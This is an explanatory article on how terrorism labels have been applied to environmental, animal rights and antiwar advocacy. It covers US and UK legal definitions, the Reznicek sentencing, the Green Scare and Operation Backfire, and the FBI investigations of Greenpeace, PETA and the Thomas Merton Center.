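# Terrorism labels and nonviolent advocacy, from the Green Scare to AI safety

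## What terrorism labels are and how they can affect lawful advocacy

A terrorism label is any public or official description of a person, group or cause as terrorist or violently extremist, from a passing remark to a legal ban. In the United States and Britain, officials, companies and commentators have applied such labels to environmental and animal rights activists, climate protesters and pro-Palestinian campaigners. Since late 2025, they have also applied them to opponents of data centers and to AI safety groups, which campaign to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Some of these labels followed real attacks, but others were applied to people who had harmed no one.

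Violent and peaceful activists often want the same thing. Someone who burns down a laboratory and someone who writes to a senator about animal experiments may hold identical beliefs about animals. A terrorism label that describes their cause, or a movement to which both loosely belong, covers the letter writer as well as the arsonist. Because the word "terrorist" brings stigma and sometimes legal powers, the letter writer may then have something to lose by continuing to advocate.

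### Four kinds of conduct

Lawful advocacy means speech, protest, boycotts, lobbying and organizing that break no law. Civil disobedience is deliberate, open and nonviolent lawbreaking for a cause, such as blocking a road or doorway. Property destruction ranges from breaking a window to arson. Violence against people includes assault, killing, and attempts or serious threats to do either.

Activists and prosecutors draw these lines in different places. Jessica Reznicek belonged to the Catholic Worker movement, a religious community committed to nonviolence. On election night in 2016, she and Ruby Montoya, a preschool teacher, set fire to excavators, a bulldozer and a crane at an empty construction site of the Dakota Access oil pipeline in Iowa. They later cut into pipeline valves with torches and publicly confessed in July 2017, as the attorney Benlloch recounts in *New Canaries, Old Coal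 Mines* (2025). Good Morning America's *Climate activist's fight against 'terrorism' sentence could impact the future of protests* reports that Reznicek considered these acts nonviolent civil disobedience, while the Justice Department sought and won a longer sentence on the ground of terrorism.

Neither description fits well. The sabotage hurt no one and damaged only private companies' equipment, as The Intercept (2022) pointed out. But the two women worked in secret and kept quiet for months, which is unusual for civil disobedience, and the judge who sentenced Reznicek found that the vandalism had created "a grave risk to others". It is more plainly called property destruction. Most of the hard cases are of this kind, because a fire set in an empty building to avoid hurting people can still kill a firefighter.

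### From a remark to a ban

Terrorism labels differ greatly in legal weight, and a public remark has none. *Why the Federal Government Can't Charge Anyone With 'Domestic Terrorism'* (Reason, 2026) reports that an immigration officer shot the activist Renée Good dead in her car, and that Vice President J.D. Vance and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem both accused her of "domestic terrorism". Two weeks later, the White House adviser Stephen Miller called Alex Pretti, whom federal officers had also killed, "a domestic terrorist". No court had tested either statement, and federal law has no charge of domestic terrorism.

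An intelligence report is less public, and a movement's members may never hear of it, but it can circulate more widely within government. Analysts at a police force or a fusion center (a US office where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence) describe the movement as a possible threat and send that description to officers, who may then view its members differently. In an investigation, the authorities go beyond describing a movement and collect information on particular people and organizations.

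A label with no legal force of its own can still lead to investigations. In 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order designating "Antifa", a loose anti-fascist movement, as a "domestic terrorist organization". No statute provides for such a designation, and it creates no new penalties for members or supporters, according to *Federal Terrorism Law and U.S. Civil Society* (2026), a guide for nonprofits from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law. But under NSPM-7, a presidential memorandum issued soon afterwards, groups that officials link to domestic terrorism can face tax scrutiny, financial surveillance and criminal investigation. The memorandum also directs the attorney general to send the White House a list of groups to designate, according to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum* summary.

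Criminal statutes have more serious consequences. Some protect a particular industry, like the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006 (AETA), a US federal law covering businesses that use or sell animals. Others apply more generally, such as the federal law against giving "material support", which can mean almost any property or service, to someone preparing one of a list of terrorism-related offenses. ICNL notes that the list includes arson and damage to an energy facility, that the maximum penalty is 15 years in prison if nobody dies, and that the supporter must know or intend that the help will be used for such an offense. A court can also treat an ordinary crime as terrorism after conviction and impose a longer sentence.

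The most severe terrorism label is a ban. In Britain the government can proscribe an organization as terrorist, which makes it a crime to belong to or support the group, regardless of what else a person has done. The United States has no equivalent for domestic groups, because the State Department can list only foreign organizations. The Treasury can, however, freeze the assets of US groups under a separate sanctions order. ICNL counts nine American nonprofits whose assets it has frozen this way since 2001, all accused of supporting foreign organizations or individuals involved in terrorism.

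### The American definition and the terrorism enhancement

Federal law defines domestic terrorism in 18 U.S.C. 2331(5), a provision that Congress added in the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001. An act has to meet three conditions:

- It is dangerous to human life and violates federal or state criminal law.
- It appears intended to intimidate or coerce a civilian population, to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion, or to affect government conduct by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping.
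- It takes place mainly within the United States.

The definition does not create a crime. "No federal criminal provision expressly prohibits 'domestic terrorism,'" according to the Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Terrorism* (2021), so prosecutors charge arson, murder or explosives crimes instead. Because the definition requires danger to life, it also excludes lawful advocacy, nearly all civil disobedience and much vandalism. Other federal definitions are looser. The one in homeland security law, which the Congressional Research Service has compared with several others, also covers crimes "potentially destructive of critical infrastructure", even if they endanger no one's life.

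Sentencing depends on another definition. The terrorism enhancement, section 3A1.4 of the federal sentencing guidelines, applies to a felony that "involved, or was intended to promote, a federal crime of terrorism". *Sentencing Terror in All Forms* (Sarrafian, 2026) sets out the two parts of that term. The crime must appear on a statutory list, and the offender must have meant to influence government conduct by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against that conduct. The definition has no general requirement that the crime endanger life, and the list includes damaging an energy facility. A judge decides whether the enhancement applies, and the government need only prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), a much lower standard than a jury uses to convict.

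Defendants fear the terrorism enhancement because of how much it can raise the recommended sentence. Federal judges start from a table that gives a recommended range in months for each combination of 43 offense levels and six criminal history categories. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010), the enhancement adds 12 levels, or more if needed to reach level 32. It also moves the defendant into category VI, the one for the longest criminal records, even if the defendant has no record.

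Reznicek pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to damage an energy facility. The figures below combine the starting offense level and criminal history that Benlloch reports for her with the ranges in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025).

| | Without the enhancement | With the enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting offense level | 23 | 23 |
| Terrorism enhancement | none | +12 |
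| Reduction for accepting responsibility | −3 | −3 |
| Final offense level | 20 | 32 |
| Criminal history category | II | VI |
| Recommended range | 37–46 months | 210–262 months |

The crime carries a maximum of 20 years, so the top of the higher range was capped at 240 months. Both parts of the rule raised her range. At level 32 with her actual criminal history, it would have been 135 to 168 months, and the move to category VI accounted for the rest of the increase.

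The guidelines are advisory, and the judge went well below them, to 96 months. On appeal, Reznicek argued that she had attacked a private company and had neither coerced the government nor retaliated against it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit did not settle the point in *United States v. Jessica Reznicek* (2022). It held that any error was harmless because the trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same with or without the label. Taken at face value, that means the label added no prison time. This can't be tested, but Benlloch doubts it, arguing that a recommendation of 210 months makes 96 look moderate when it is more than double the top of the ordinary range.

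Few people receive the enhancement. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *National Defense Offenses* factsheet, 160 people received it in the five years to fiscal 2025, while federal courts sentence tens of thousands of people each year. The average sentence for those who received it in fiscal 2025 was 196 months.

### The British definition and the idea of extremism

Britain has a single statutory definition of terrorism, in the Terrorism Act 2000, and it is wider than the main American one. It covers using or threatening certain kinds of action to influence the government or an international governmental organization, or to intimidate the public, for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Terrorism* page lists these actions: serious violence against a person, serious damage to property, endangering another person's life, creating a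 serious risk to public health or safety, and seriously disrupting an electronic system. Serious property damage can therefore qualify even if it endangers no one's life and is meant only to influence the government, not to intimidate or coerce anyone.

Read literally, this definition covers much sabotage that no one has prosecuted as terrorism. Tecca (2026), in *What would a good definition of ‘terrorism’ look like?*, written for the civil liberties group Liberty, argues that Parliament deliberately drew the definition too broadly and left officials to choose when to use it. The ban on the protest group Palestine Action was, she writes, the first based on property damage alone. Liberty wants the law to refer to coercing, compelling or subverting a government, and to count property damage only where it seriously endangers life, national security or public health and safety, or involves arson,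 explosives or firearms. That narrower test would exclude most paint damage and broken glass, but it could still cover Reznicek's fires.

"Extremism" is looser still, and in Britain it is mainly a policy term. The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* (2024) defines it as promoting "an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance" with one of three aims: to destroy other people's rights, to overturn parliamentary democracy, or to create a "permissive environment" for others to do either. The government acknowledged that most extremist activity is legal and said the definition was not meant for protest groups that "at times may cross into disruption" without threatening rights or democracy.

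JURIST's *UK government releases new definition of ‘extremism’* (2024) reported that groups that meet the definition lose access to government funding. One listed warning sign is regularly associating, "without providing critical challenge", with people who have behaved in extremist ways, so a group can come under suspicion for the people it deals with as well as for its own actions.

### Why authorities use labels, and why they look early

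Some people labelled as terrorists did commit or plan terrible violence. The terrorism enhancement began in 1994 as a rule for international terrorism, and Congress extended it to domestic crimes after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people and injured 850. Waiting until a crime is complete is a poor way to prevent attacks. Sarrafian describes the case of John Jordi, whom a grand jury indicted after he bought gasoline, flares and a handgun to bomb abortion clinics. The fact that millions of Americans share Jordi's view of abortion and would never hurt anyone was no reason for the police to ignore him.

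Early detection nearly always means looking at things that are legal in themselves, such as purchases, travel, conversation and membership. Even critics of the current laws, such as Tecca, accept that human rights law obliges the state to act against planned attacks. American courts also appear to have mostly kept the heavier penalties for serious cases. The legal scholar Shirin Sinnar, whom Benlloch cites, found in 2019 that every reported appeals decision upholding the sentencing enhancement for domestic terrorism involved violence or a conspiracy to commit it.

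So the dispute is usually about where police should start looking for the next Jordi, rather than whether they should look. Even an inquiry that starts with signs that particular people are planning a crime will affect some innocent acquaintances, but one that starts with a cause will affect mostly innocent people, because most people in any cause are innocent.

### Three effects and the evidence for them

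Critics of terrorism labels usually allege one of three harms. The most familiar is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or association because they fear punishment, surveillance or stigma. Showing this requires evidence that the label stopped people who would otherwise have marched, donated or spoken. Falling membership is only suggestive, since campaigns also shrink when they lose or when news coverage shifts to other subjects. A comparison with a similar, unlabelled group is better evidence, as are surveys and experiments, which researchers have used to measure such effects. A leader's complaint of intimidation is some evidence, but a movement can also gain recruits from being attacked.

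Just Security's *How the Domestic Terrorist Label Endangers Rights and Drives Extremist Violence* accuses the Trump administration of misusing the label to suppress speech, association and petition. This accusation concerns motive, which is separate from effect, since an official may try to silence people and fail, or may silence them without meaning to.

The best evidence of surveillance is an agency's own files, whether they come out through a records request, a lawsuit, an official inquiry or a leak. The files have to show that officers watched lawful activity, and ideally why. If the officers had a specific tip about a planned arson, the terrorism label may have had little to do with the surveillance. A lack of documents proves little, because agencies keep such work secret.

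Policy that favors the industry under protest is the hardest effect to demonstrate, whether it takes the form of a new statute, a change in prosecutors' priorities or a regulation that never passes. Useful evidence includes companies using the label in their lobbying, lawmakers repeating it, and a measure that protects the industry more than existing arson or trespass law did. Timing alone is weak evidence. Before prosecutors charged Reznicek in 2019, 84 members of Congress had written to Attorney General Jeff Sessions asking for domestic terrorism charges against pipeline protesters, and Benlloch notes that sympathetic journalists saw the sequence as significant. But Reznicek had stood in front of a state utilities office and confessed to burning construction machinery, so prosecutors probably didn't need the letter to act. A Justice Department memo citing the letter as a reason to seek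 the terrorism enhancement would be much stronger evidence.

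## The Green Scare and the rise of the term eco-terrorism

The idea that environmental sabotage is a form of terrorism was already more than thirty years old when prosecutors charged Reznicek. Eco-terrorism is a contested term for crimes, mostly against property, committed for environmental or animal rights causes. The American writer Ron Arnold claimed to have coined it, according to DeSmog's *Ron Arnold (Deceased)*, and an NYU Press essay on the term also traces it to him. By the mid-2000s FBI officials were using it for what they considered the leading domestic terrorism threat. Critics call the crackdown of those years the Green Scare, after the anti-communist Red Scares, a comparison the journalist Will Potter helped popularize.

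### Ron Arnold's definition

Arnold's article *Eco-Terrorism* appeared in the libertarian magazine *Reason* in 1983. It opened with four cases: the dynamiting of an electrical substation in British Columbia, the firebombing of a herbicide-spraying helicopter in Oregon, the burning of a bridge in Montana, and the removal of survey stakes along a planned road to an oil drilling site in Wyoming. The substation attack did $6 million in damage, and the removal of the stakes did about $5,000. Arnold called all four eco-terrorism, which he defined as the "deliberate destruction of the artifacts of industrial civilization" in the name of environmental protection. His definition did not require danger to people, although the article also described protesters with knives and clubs attacking a Forest Service crew.

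Much of the article concerned peaceful organizations. Arnold cited research on social movements by Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine to argue that radicals make moderates' demands look reasonable. He wrote that groups such as the Sierra Club therefore gained from sabotage and could promote it indirectly by refusing to disown the people who advocated it. He did not accuse the older conservation groups of sabotage, and he dismissed the idea of a conspiracy run from Moscow. Michael McCloskey, the Sierra Club's executive director, had told him that the club had no more duty to go around denouncing extremists than the Republican and Democratic parties did.

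Arnold became executive vice president of the Center for the Defense of Free Enterprise, a pro-business group, and a founder of the Wise Use movement, which wanted more logging, mining and development on federal land. In a law review article on the vilification of environmental activists, Smith (2008) quotes Arnold as saying, "We want to destroy environmentalists by taking their money and their members." Smith argues that industry groups promoted the terrorism label to protect their profits. The explosions in British Columbia were real, but Arnold's motives may help explain why the definition was so broad.

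The term stayed broad. In 1997 Arnold launched his book *EcoTerror* at a news conference in the US Capitol. Its subtitle invoked the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people. According to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *News Conference on Eco-Terrorist Violence* (1997), the book detailed more than 1,000 crimes "to save nature", ranging from forcible obstruction to murder. Such a count can include both road blockades and killings.

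### What the liberation fronts did

People acting for two movements committed most of the crimes that later worried the FBI. The Animal Liberation Front (ALF) began in Britain in the mid-1970s and reached the United States later that decade. The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) followed in 1992 and took up environmental causes. Neither had a membership list or collected dues. Lewis (2004), a senior FBI counterterrorism official, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people joined the ALF by taking "direct action", usually a crime intended to cost a company money. Small groups picked their own targets, and someone then sent the press an anonymous communiqué claiming the attack for the ALF or ELF.

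Activists broke into laboratories, released mink from fur farms, vandalized equipment and set fires. In the best-known fire, in October 1998, ELF members burned buildings and ski lifts at the Vail ski resort in Colorado. They said in a communiqué that they had acted on behalf of the lynx, whose habitat the resort's expansion threatened. The attack caused $12 million in damage, according to HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, and hurt no one.

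Both movements told supporters not to harm "any animal, human and nonhuman". Lewis acknowledged that they had generally kept to this, but thought their restraint was weakening. In August 2003 two pipe bombs went off at Chiron, a California biotechnology company that activists had targeted because of its links to Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British animal-testing company. A month later a bomb wrapped in nails exploded at another company, Shaklee. Nobody was hurt in either attack, but the nails make it hard to describe the second as an attack on property alone. A group calling itself the Revolutionary Cells of the Animal Liberation Brigade claimed responsibility for the Shaklee bombing and declared that customers "and their families" were legitimate targets.

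### How the FBI came to rank eco-terrorism first

Congress had been hearing about eco-terrorism for several years by then, often from people in the industries under attack. In 1998 Bruce Vincent, from the timber town of Libby, Montana, told a House subcommittee how eco-terrorists had frightened his family. A House hearing on the national forests followed in February 2002, five months after the September 11 attacks. Nethercutt (2002), in *Eco-terrorism and Lawlessness on the National Forests*, complained that people had treated these crimes as local concerns for too long. At the same hearing, Berman (2002) listed ELF and ALF actions ranging from smashing bank windows to putting bombs under meat delivery trucks. Richard Berman ran the Center for Consumer Freedom, a lobbying group backed by restaurant and food companies. Its research director testified at a Senate hearing on eco-terrorism in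 2005.

In May 2004 the FBI's Lewis estimated that the two fronts and related groups had committed more than 1,100 criminal acts in the United States since 1976, causing about $110 million in damage. A large part of that sum came from one fire, the August 2003 arson at an unfinished condominium complex in San Diego. Lewis put its cost at $50 million, while the figure at the 2005 hearing was $22 million.

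A year later, in a written statement, Lewis (2005) counted more than 1,200 incidents between January 1990 and June 2004. This total is hard to reconcile with the earlier one, because it is larger but covers a much shorter period. Lewis told senators that it combined cases investigators had opened with actions activists had claimed on their websites. Most of the incidents were probably minor. Lewis classed nearly 70 percent of the movements' actions since 1977 as "acts of violence, ranging in seriousness", but he counted arson separately, at only about 10 percent, so much of the "violence" must have been vandalism. *When Talk Turns to Terror* (2005), an FBI web page from the following week, included spray-painting cars among the 1,200 "crimes and acts of domestic terrorism".

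In his written statement, Lewis called these movements one of the most serious domestic terrorism threats. He went further under questioning, telling Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, that "the No. 1 domestic terrorism threat is the eco-terrorism animal rights movement" (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Eco-terrorism Specifically Examining the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front*, 2007).

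The ranking was based on the number of crimes, their cost and their geographic spread. Lewis said that anti-abortion extremists, "even though they have had killings", could not compare in frequency. Lautenberg pointed out that at least five attacks on abortion doctors had been fatal since 1993, and that no incident of environmental terrorism had killed anyone. The committee's Republican chairman, James Inhofe, agreed that there had been no deaths but thought they were only a matter of time. A ranking by lives lost would have put the movement well below anti-abortion and far-right extremists.

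Inhofe also defined terrorism more loosely than the law did. He told the committee that the PATRIOT Act covered unlawful force "against people or property" for a political or social objective. He left out the act's requirement of danger to human life, which made his definition much easier to apply to vandalism such as spray-painting.

The FBI also used the hearings to ask for new powers. In both years, Lewis said that the existing federal law protecting animal businesses missed many of the activists' crimes, and Congress replaced it with the broader AETA in 2006. Because an FBI official requested the change in testimony about eco-terrorism, the link between the label and the new law is better documented than in most cases, although the bombings would have been a strong argument for the law even without the label.

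### Operation Backfire

Operation Backfire, the FBI's investigation of the cell behind the Vail fire, was its biggest success against the ELF. Between 1996 and 2001, as many as 16 people conspired to burn government and private property in five western states, according to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Tankersley* (2008). Their targets included ranger stations, a horse slaughterhouse, timber companies, a car dealership and a university research center. Some of them met in what they called the Book Club to study lock-picking, computer security and how to make firebomb timers.

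Investigators had few good leads until Jacob Ferguson, an ELF leader who had helped set several of the fires, agreed to cooperate after prosecutors charged him over separate incidents. He secretly recorded conversations with former accomplices, and the arrests began in December 2005. Ten people pleaded guilty in Oregon, and six of them cooperated, according to *Ten ELF/ALF Activists Sentenced* in the anarchist magazine Fifth Estate. The security news site OODA Loop reported that their sentences in 2007 ranged from about three to 13 years.

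The government asked Judge Ann Aiken to apply the terrorism enhancement to all ten defendants. Prosecutors compared the night-time arsons to those of the Ku Klux Klan. According to Markowitz Herbold's *Oregon's Historic Case of Eco-sabotage*, defense lawyers replied that their clients had taken extraordinary precautions to avoid hurting anyone. But the enhancement depended mainly on whether each crime was meant to influence the government or retaliate against it, not on those precautions.

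Aiken required clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual preponderance of the evidence, because the enhancement would more than double the recommended sentence for every defendant. She then considered each crime separately. Kevin Tubbs, for example, had pleaded guilty in connection with nine arsons, and the enhancement applied to only some of those convictions.

Kendall Tankersley's case shows how fine the distinction could be. In December 1998 Tankersley was a lookout for a failed attempt to burn the Oregon headquarters of U.S. Forest Industries, a private timber company. Five days later she drove Ferguson back to try again and minded his infant son while he set the timers. The fire destroyed the building and caused almost $1 million in damage. Prosecutors argued that the attack was aimed at the government, since most of the timber contracts handled by the company's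 Colorado office were with the US Forest Service. But the only grievance in the communiqué was corporate greed, and Aiken ruled that the enhancement did not apply.

Aiken still added 12 offense levels. She thought it unfair for members of one conspiracy to receive very different sentences because some had burned government buildings and others private ones, and she worried about giving the impression that "we have a pass on private property". The increase brought Tankersley to the same offense level as the enhancement would have, though Aiken did not also move her into the highest criminal history category. After reductions for cooperation and other factors, the sentence was 41 months, which the Ninth Circuit upheld.

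By then, the guidelines included a version of Aiken's approach. A note in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's (2007) manual allows a longer sentence when someone commits one of the listed crimes to intimidate civilians rather than the government. Aiken used the 2000 edition, which lacked the note, and relied on her general discretion.

Eugene Weekly's *Hard Time* (2007) and Fifth Estate both report that eight defendants received the enhancement, while the Civil Rights Outreach Committee's *Final Sentencing in Oregon Eco-Sabotage Cases* (2007), a press release from supporters, implies seven. Tankersley's case suggests that the formal label affected sentence length less than critics sometimes assume. But Eugene Weekly reported that defendants with the enhancement might serve their sentences in maximum-security prisons or in facilities designated for terrorists.

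In the Backfire cases, Aiken would not infer an attack on the government from a timber company's federal contracts, but Reznicek received the terrorism enhancement for sabotaging a private pipeline. Reznicek's 96-month sentence was nearly double the 51 months that Jonathan Paul, a Backfire defendant without the enhancement, received for his part in the arsons. The comparison is rough because the charges and the defendants' records differed.

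Targets of sabotage still often use the word "eco-terrorist". In 2024, after an arson attack cut power to Tesla's factory near Berlin, Elon Musk called the people behind it "eco-terrorists".

### The dispute over whether it was terrorism

Scholars disagree about the label partly because they count different things. Beck's *On the Radical Cusp* identifies 84 American eco-terrorist events between 1998 and 2005, using a terrorism research institute's incident database. An HSToday article that treats the movement as an early form of anti-tech extremism reports more than 189 ALF and ELF attacks over three decades.

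| Source | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold's *EcoTerror* | To 1997 | More than 1,000 crimes, from obstruction to murder |
| Lewis, 2004 | From 1976 | More than 1,100 criminal acts |
| Lewis, 2005 | January 1990 to June 2004 | More than 1,200 incidents |
| Beck | 1998 to 2005 | 84 events |
| HSToday | More than three decades | More than 189 vandalism and arson attacks |

By these figures, the FBI counted about 83 incidents a year and Beck about 10. The most likely explanation is that the FBI included almost any crime that activists claimed, while the database Beck used included only incidents its compilers had classified as terrorism.

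Michael Loadenthal, a sociologist who has compiled his own data on such attacks, complained in an interview with the Fletcher Security Review (2018) that studies and threat assessments rarely explain where their data came from or why they included particular incidents. The FBI's two totals are an example. In the same interview, he goes much further, arguing that the animal and earth liberation movement should have "little to no place" in discussions of terrorism. Some critics consider him too close to his subject, a charge he rejects.

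The political scientists Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde (2014) take a more moderate position in *Ecoterrorism*. They examined the movement's actions and concluded that the term fits only a small proportion of them, and that counterterrorism measures should be limited to those. In Good Authority's *Ecoterrorism*, a summary of the article, they added that the FBI's ranking would probably have stunned most academic experts on terrorism. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they also say those experts had paid the subject little attention.

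Others reject the term on principle. In *Eco-terrorism or Justified Resistance*, Vanderheiden argues that terrorism means attacking people and that extending the term to attacks on objects confuses two different wrongs, although he also thinks sabotage needs moral limits. His argument works well for pulling up survey stakes but less well for arson, which can endanger people. Carson Carroll of the federal firearms and explosives bureau told the 2005 hearing that firefighters at an ELF arson of a Boise Cascade office in Oregon had pulled back just before the roof collapsed. The San Diego fire forced more than 400 people out of their homes. The arsonists' care helped prevent deaths, but so did a good deal of luck.

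The main purpose of an arson may be to frighten people rather than to damage the building. *Animal rights and environmental terrorism*, a journal article that tests different kinds of activism against definitions of terrorism, notes that terrorists usually want to frighten many more people than they attack. The communiqué about U.S. Forest Industries openly called the fire "a warning, to all others responsible". An arson that endangers firefighters and threatens a whole industry comes close to the ordinary meaning of terrorism, and both it and a nail bomb can meet the American legal definition. But the same reasoning excludes most of what the FBI counted, because painting a car or releasing mink rarely puts anyone's life at risk.

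### People who set no fires

Courts have applied even the formal terrorism enhancement to people who set no fires. Katherine Christianson and Bryan Rivera belonged to an ELF group that destroyed trees in a US Forest Service experiment in Wisconsin, partly by cutting away rings of bark. They pleaded guilty to damaging government property. The trial judge put the loss at $424,361 and found that Christianson had meant to influence the government, according to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Christianson*. With the enhancement, both faced a recommended range of 151 to 188 months. The judge sentenced Christianson to 24 months and Rivera to 36, according to the legal database vLex. The appeals court upheld the enhancement, but sentences so far below the range suggest that the trial judge thought the range much too severe for what they had done.

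At the 2005 Senate hearing, the label spread to people not accused of any attack. Inhofe wanted to examine "the culture and the climate of support for criminally based activism". He said the ELF and ALF, like Al Qaeda, needed money, members and media attention, and that mainstream activists had helped them get all three. His main example was People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), a large animal rights charity, which he accused of giving money to ELF and ALF members. He raised the possibility of subpoenaing PETA's president, Ingrid Newkirk, and Steven Best, a University of Texas professor who defended the ALF in speeches and writing.

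The committee's inquiry had effects before the hearing. Inhofe reported that Amazon had removed its advertisement from the ELF's website, where it had been paying the group a commission on book sales, and that the two fronts could no longer collect donations online. Cutting off money to groups that publish instructions for firebombs is easier to defend than treating public support for them as part of the crime, because American law generally protects even speech that praises lawbreaking, unless the speech is likely to incite immediate lawbreaking.

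Several senators objected to the wider accusation. James Jeffords, an independent from Vermont, submitted a letter in which Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and other leading environmental groups condemned all violence. He said that Timothy McVeigh's membership in the National Rifle Association had not made that organization responsible for the Oklahoma City bombing. When Lautenberg made the same comparison, Inhofe insisted that there was "a dollar relationship" between mainstream environmental groups and the ELF and ALF.

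Lewis took a narrower view than Inhofe. When Lautenberg asked whether the Right to Life movement was a terrorist organization, Lewis hesitated because some groups in the movement had law-abiding members. In his written statement, he likewise said that the police should be concerned only with environmental and animal rights activists who used force, violence or crime. But FBI terrorism investigations during those years also reached Greenpeace and PETA.

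## FBI terrorism investigations of Greenpeace, PETA and peace groups

The best record of those investigations is a September 2010 review by Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's Inspector General, or internal watchdog. Fine's staff could read FBI case files and question the agents involved. According to a summary by his office, they examined the FBI's work between 2001 and 2006 on PETA, Greenpeace, two peace groups and a Quaker activist.

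The controversy began in March 2006, when the American Civil Liberties Union released an FBI memo it had obtained through a records request. The November 2002 memo gave the results of an investigation into "Pittsburgh anti-war activities" and described members of the Thomas Merton Center handing out leaflets downtown. It called the center "a left-wing organization advocating, among many political causes, pacifism", as The Vindicator's *FBI document raises questions on surveillance* reported. Senator Patrick Leahy questioned FBI Director Robert Mueller about the surveillance in May 2006. Representative Zoe Lofgren also wrote to Inspector General Glenn Fine, according to Slaw's *DOJ Review of FBI Investigations*. Fine's staff reviewed about 8,000 pages of FBI documents, as Catholic Herald's *Catholic Worker groups part of faulty FBI probe, says new report* noted.

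### The Thomas Merton Center

On November 29, 2002, the day after Thanksgiving, a supervisor in the FBI's Pittsburgh office sent a new agent to watch members of the Thomas Merton Center hand out leaflets against the coming war in Iraq, and told the agent to look for people from the office's international terrorism cases. The agent photographed a woman who "appeared to be of Middle Eastern descent". Pete Shell, who was there with the group, told Pittsburgh City Paper that she wasn't. Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general, called the assignment "an ill-conceived project on a slow work day" (Associated Press, 2010) but found that it had not broken the attorney general's guidelines for FBI investigations.

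The FBI's later explanations were more serious. After the ACLU requested records, FBI staff claimed that the agent had been looking for particular people. They first pointed to associates of an official at a local Islamic center, and later to a terrorism suspect based in Dallas. Relying on what they told him, Mueller testified in May 2006 that the FBI had expected persons of interest in terrorism cases to attend. Fine found no evidence that anyone at the FBI had such information at the time of the surveillance. He accepted that Mueller had misled Congress unintentionally. He thought the staff might have been extraordinarily careless, but that they had more likely been trying to justify the surveillance.

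The Pittsburgh office's interest in the center went beyond the leafleting. A memo of February 26, 2003, headed "International Terrorism Matters", described a vigil that the center was planning for the start of the war. Fine could not establish who wrote the memo or why. In August 2003 three agents came to Pittsburgh to identify "potentially destructive individuals" before protests at a trade summit in Miami. Their inquiries led them to the Pittsburgh Organizing Group, an anarchist group that often worked with the center. The group publicly opposed property destruction, but the FBI interpreted its calls for direct action as coded calls for crime.

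In January 2004 agents opened preliminary inquiries into two of the group's members and an activist from out of town, and classified the cases as domestic terrorism. Preliminary inquiries require less evidence than full investigations. One agent recruited a friend of his son as an informant. The friend had criminal charges pending, according to passages from Fine's report in emptywheel's *The Six FBI Reports Treating Merton Center Anti-War Activism as Terrorism* (2010), a critical blog post. The informant's first report described a political discussion at the Merton Center and recorded who was there and what they said. Three more reports covered planning meetings for an antiwar protest and the protest itself. Fine concluded that this material was almost entirely about the political speech of people the FBI was not investigating.

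The FBI found no plans for a federal crime. It closed the individual cases by early 2005 and the case on the group as a whole in 2006. An agent told Fine's staff that the group had come to the FBI's attention because "we are looking for work". Fine judged that the grounds for all three inquiries were thin, and that the grounds for one were insufficient under the guidelines.

### PETA and Greenpeace

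The PETA investigations had a more substantial purpose. Agents in Norfolk, Virginia, investigated PETA and several individuals to find out whether the group or its leaders were paying for or directing crimes by the Animal Liberation Front. Inhofe raised the same suspicion at the 2005 hearing where the FBI ranked eco-terrorism first among domestic terrorism threats. Financing arson is a crime whatever the cause, and Fine found that the FBI had followed the guidelines in opening most of these cases.

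He was more critical of how far the investigations went. He questioned whether agents had enough evidence to open several as full investigations, and found that the facts recorded about one person did not justify any investigation. The FBI kept one case open for six years, which he called unreasonable and contrary to FBI policy. The office's summary mentions no charges against PETA or its leaders. PETA accused the FBI of "McCarthyite tactics", according to a Washington Post extract published by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

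Fine reached opposite conclusions about two investigations of Greenpeace. In Alaska, agents had evidence that protesters might break federal laws, including the law against damaging energy facilities that prosecutors later used to charge Reznicek. Fine found this evidence sufficient to justify a preliminary inquiry and then a full investigation, in which agents collected information about the activists' travel and protest plans.

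The Texas case was much weaker. Agents in Dallas opened it on May 17, 2004, because they feared Greenpeace would disrupt ExxonMobil's shareholder meeting a week later. They had some reason to, since police had arrested Greenpeace activists at protests around the company's meetings in 2002 and 2003. Greenpeace's research director, Kert Davies, told NBC DFW that "we actually shut the building down for awhile". But local police usually handle blocked buildings, and the FBI agent in charge could not tell Fine's staff which federal crime he had in mind when he opened the case. Later documents listed several possible crimes, including conspiracy and traveling to riot.

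The 2004 meeting passed without disruption, but the agent kept the investigation open, reasoning that a quiet meeting one year did not rule out crimes at the next. That reasoning could justify keeping an investigation open indefinitely. Agents monitored the license plates of people the four activists met, and in April 2005 they secretly installed at least two cameras. The case also covered protests planned against the paper company Kimberly-Clark. The investigation lasted three years and ended in 2007 without charges.

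Davies accused the FBI of "spying on behalf of corporations". The investigation certainly served the companies' interests, but the Inspector General's summary mentions no request from either one. The agents' own worry about the shareholder meeting is enough to explain why they started the investigation.

### The Catholic Worker and Glen Milner

Several FBI field offices had produced documents about members of the Catholic Worker, the pacifist movement to which Reznicek belonged. They did so at different times and for different reasons, not as part of a single investigation. Fine was mainly concerned about two documents in a domestic terrorism file about members who had peacefully trespassed on a military site. The FBI was allowed to keep the information because such trespass is a federal crime, but it had said at various times that it had no interest in nonviolent civil disobedience.

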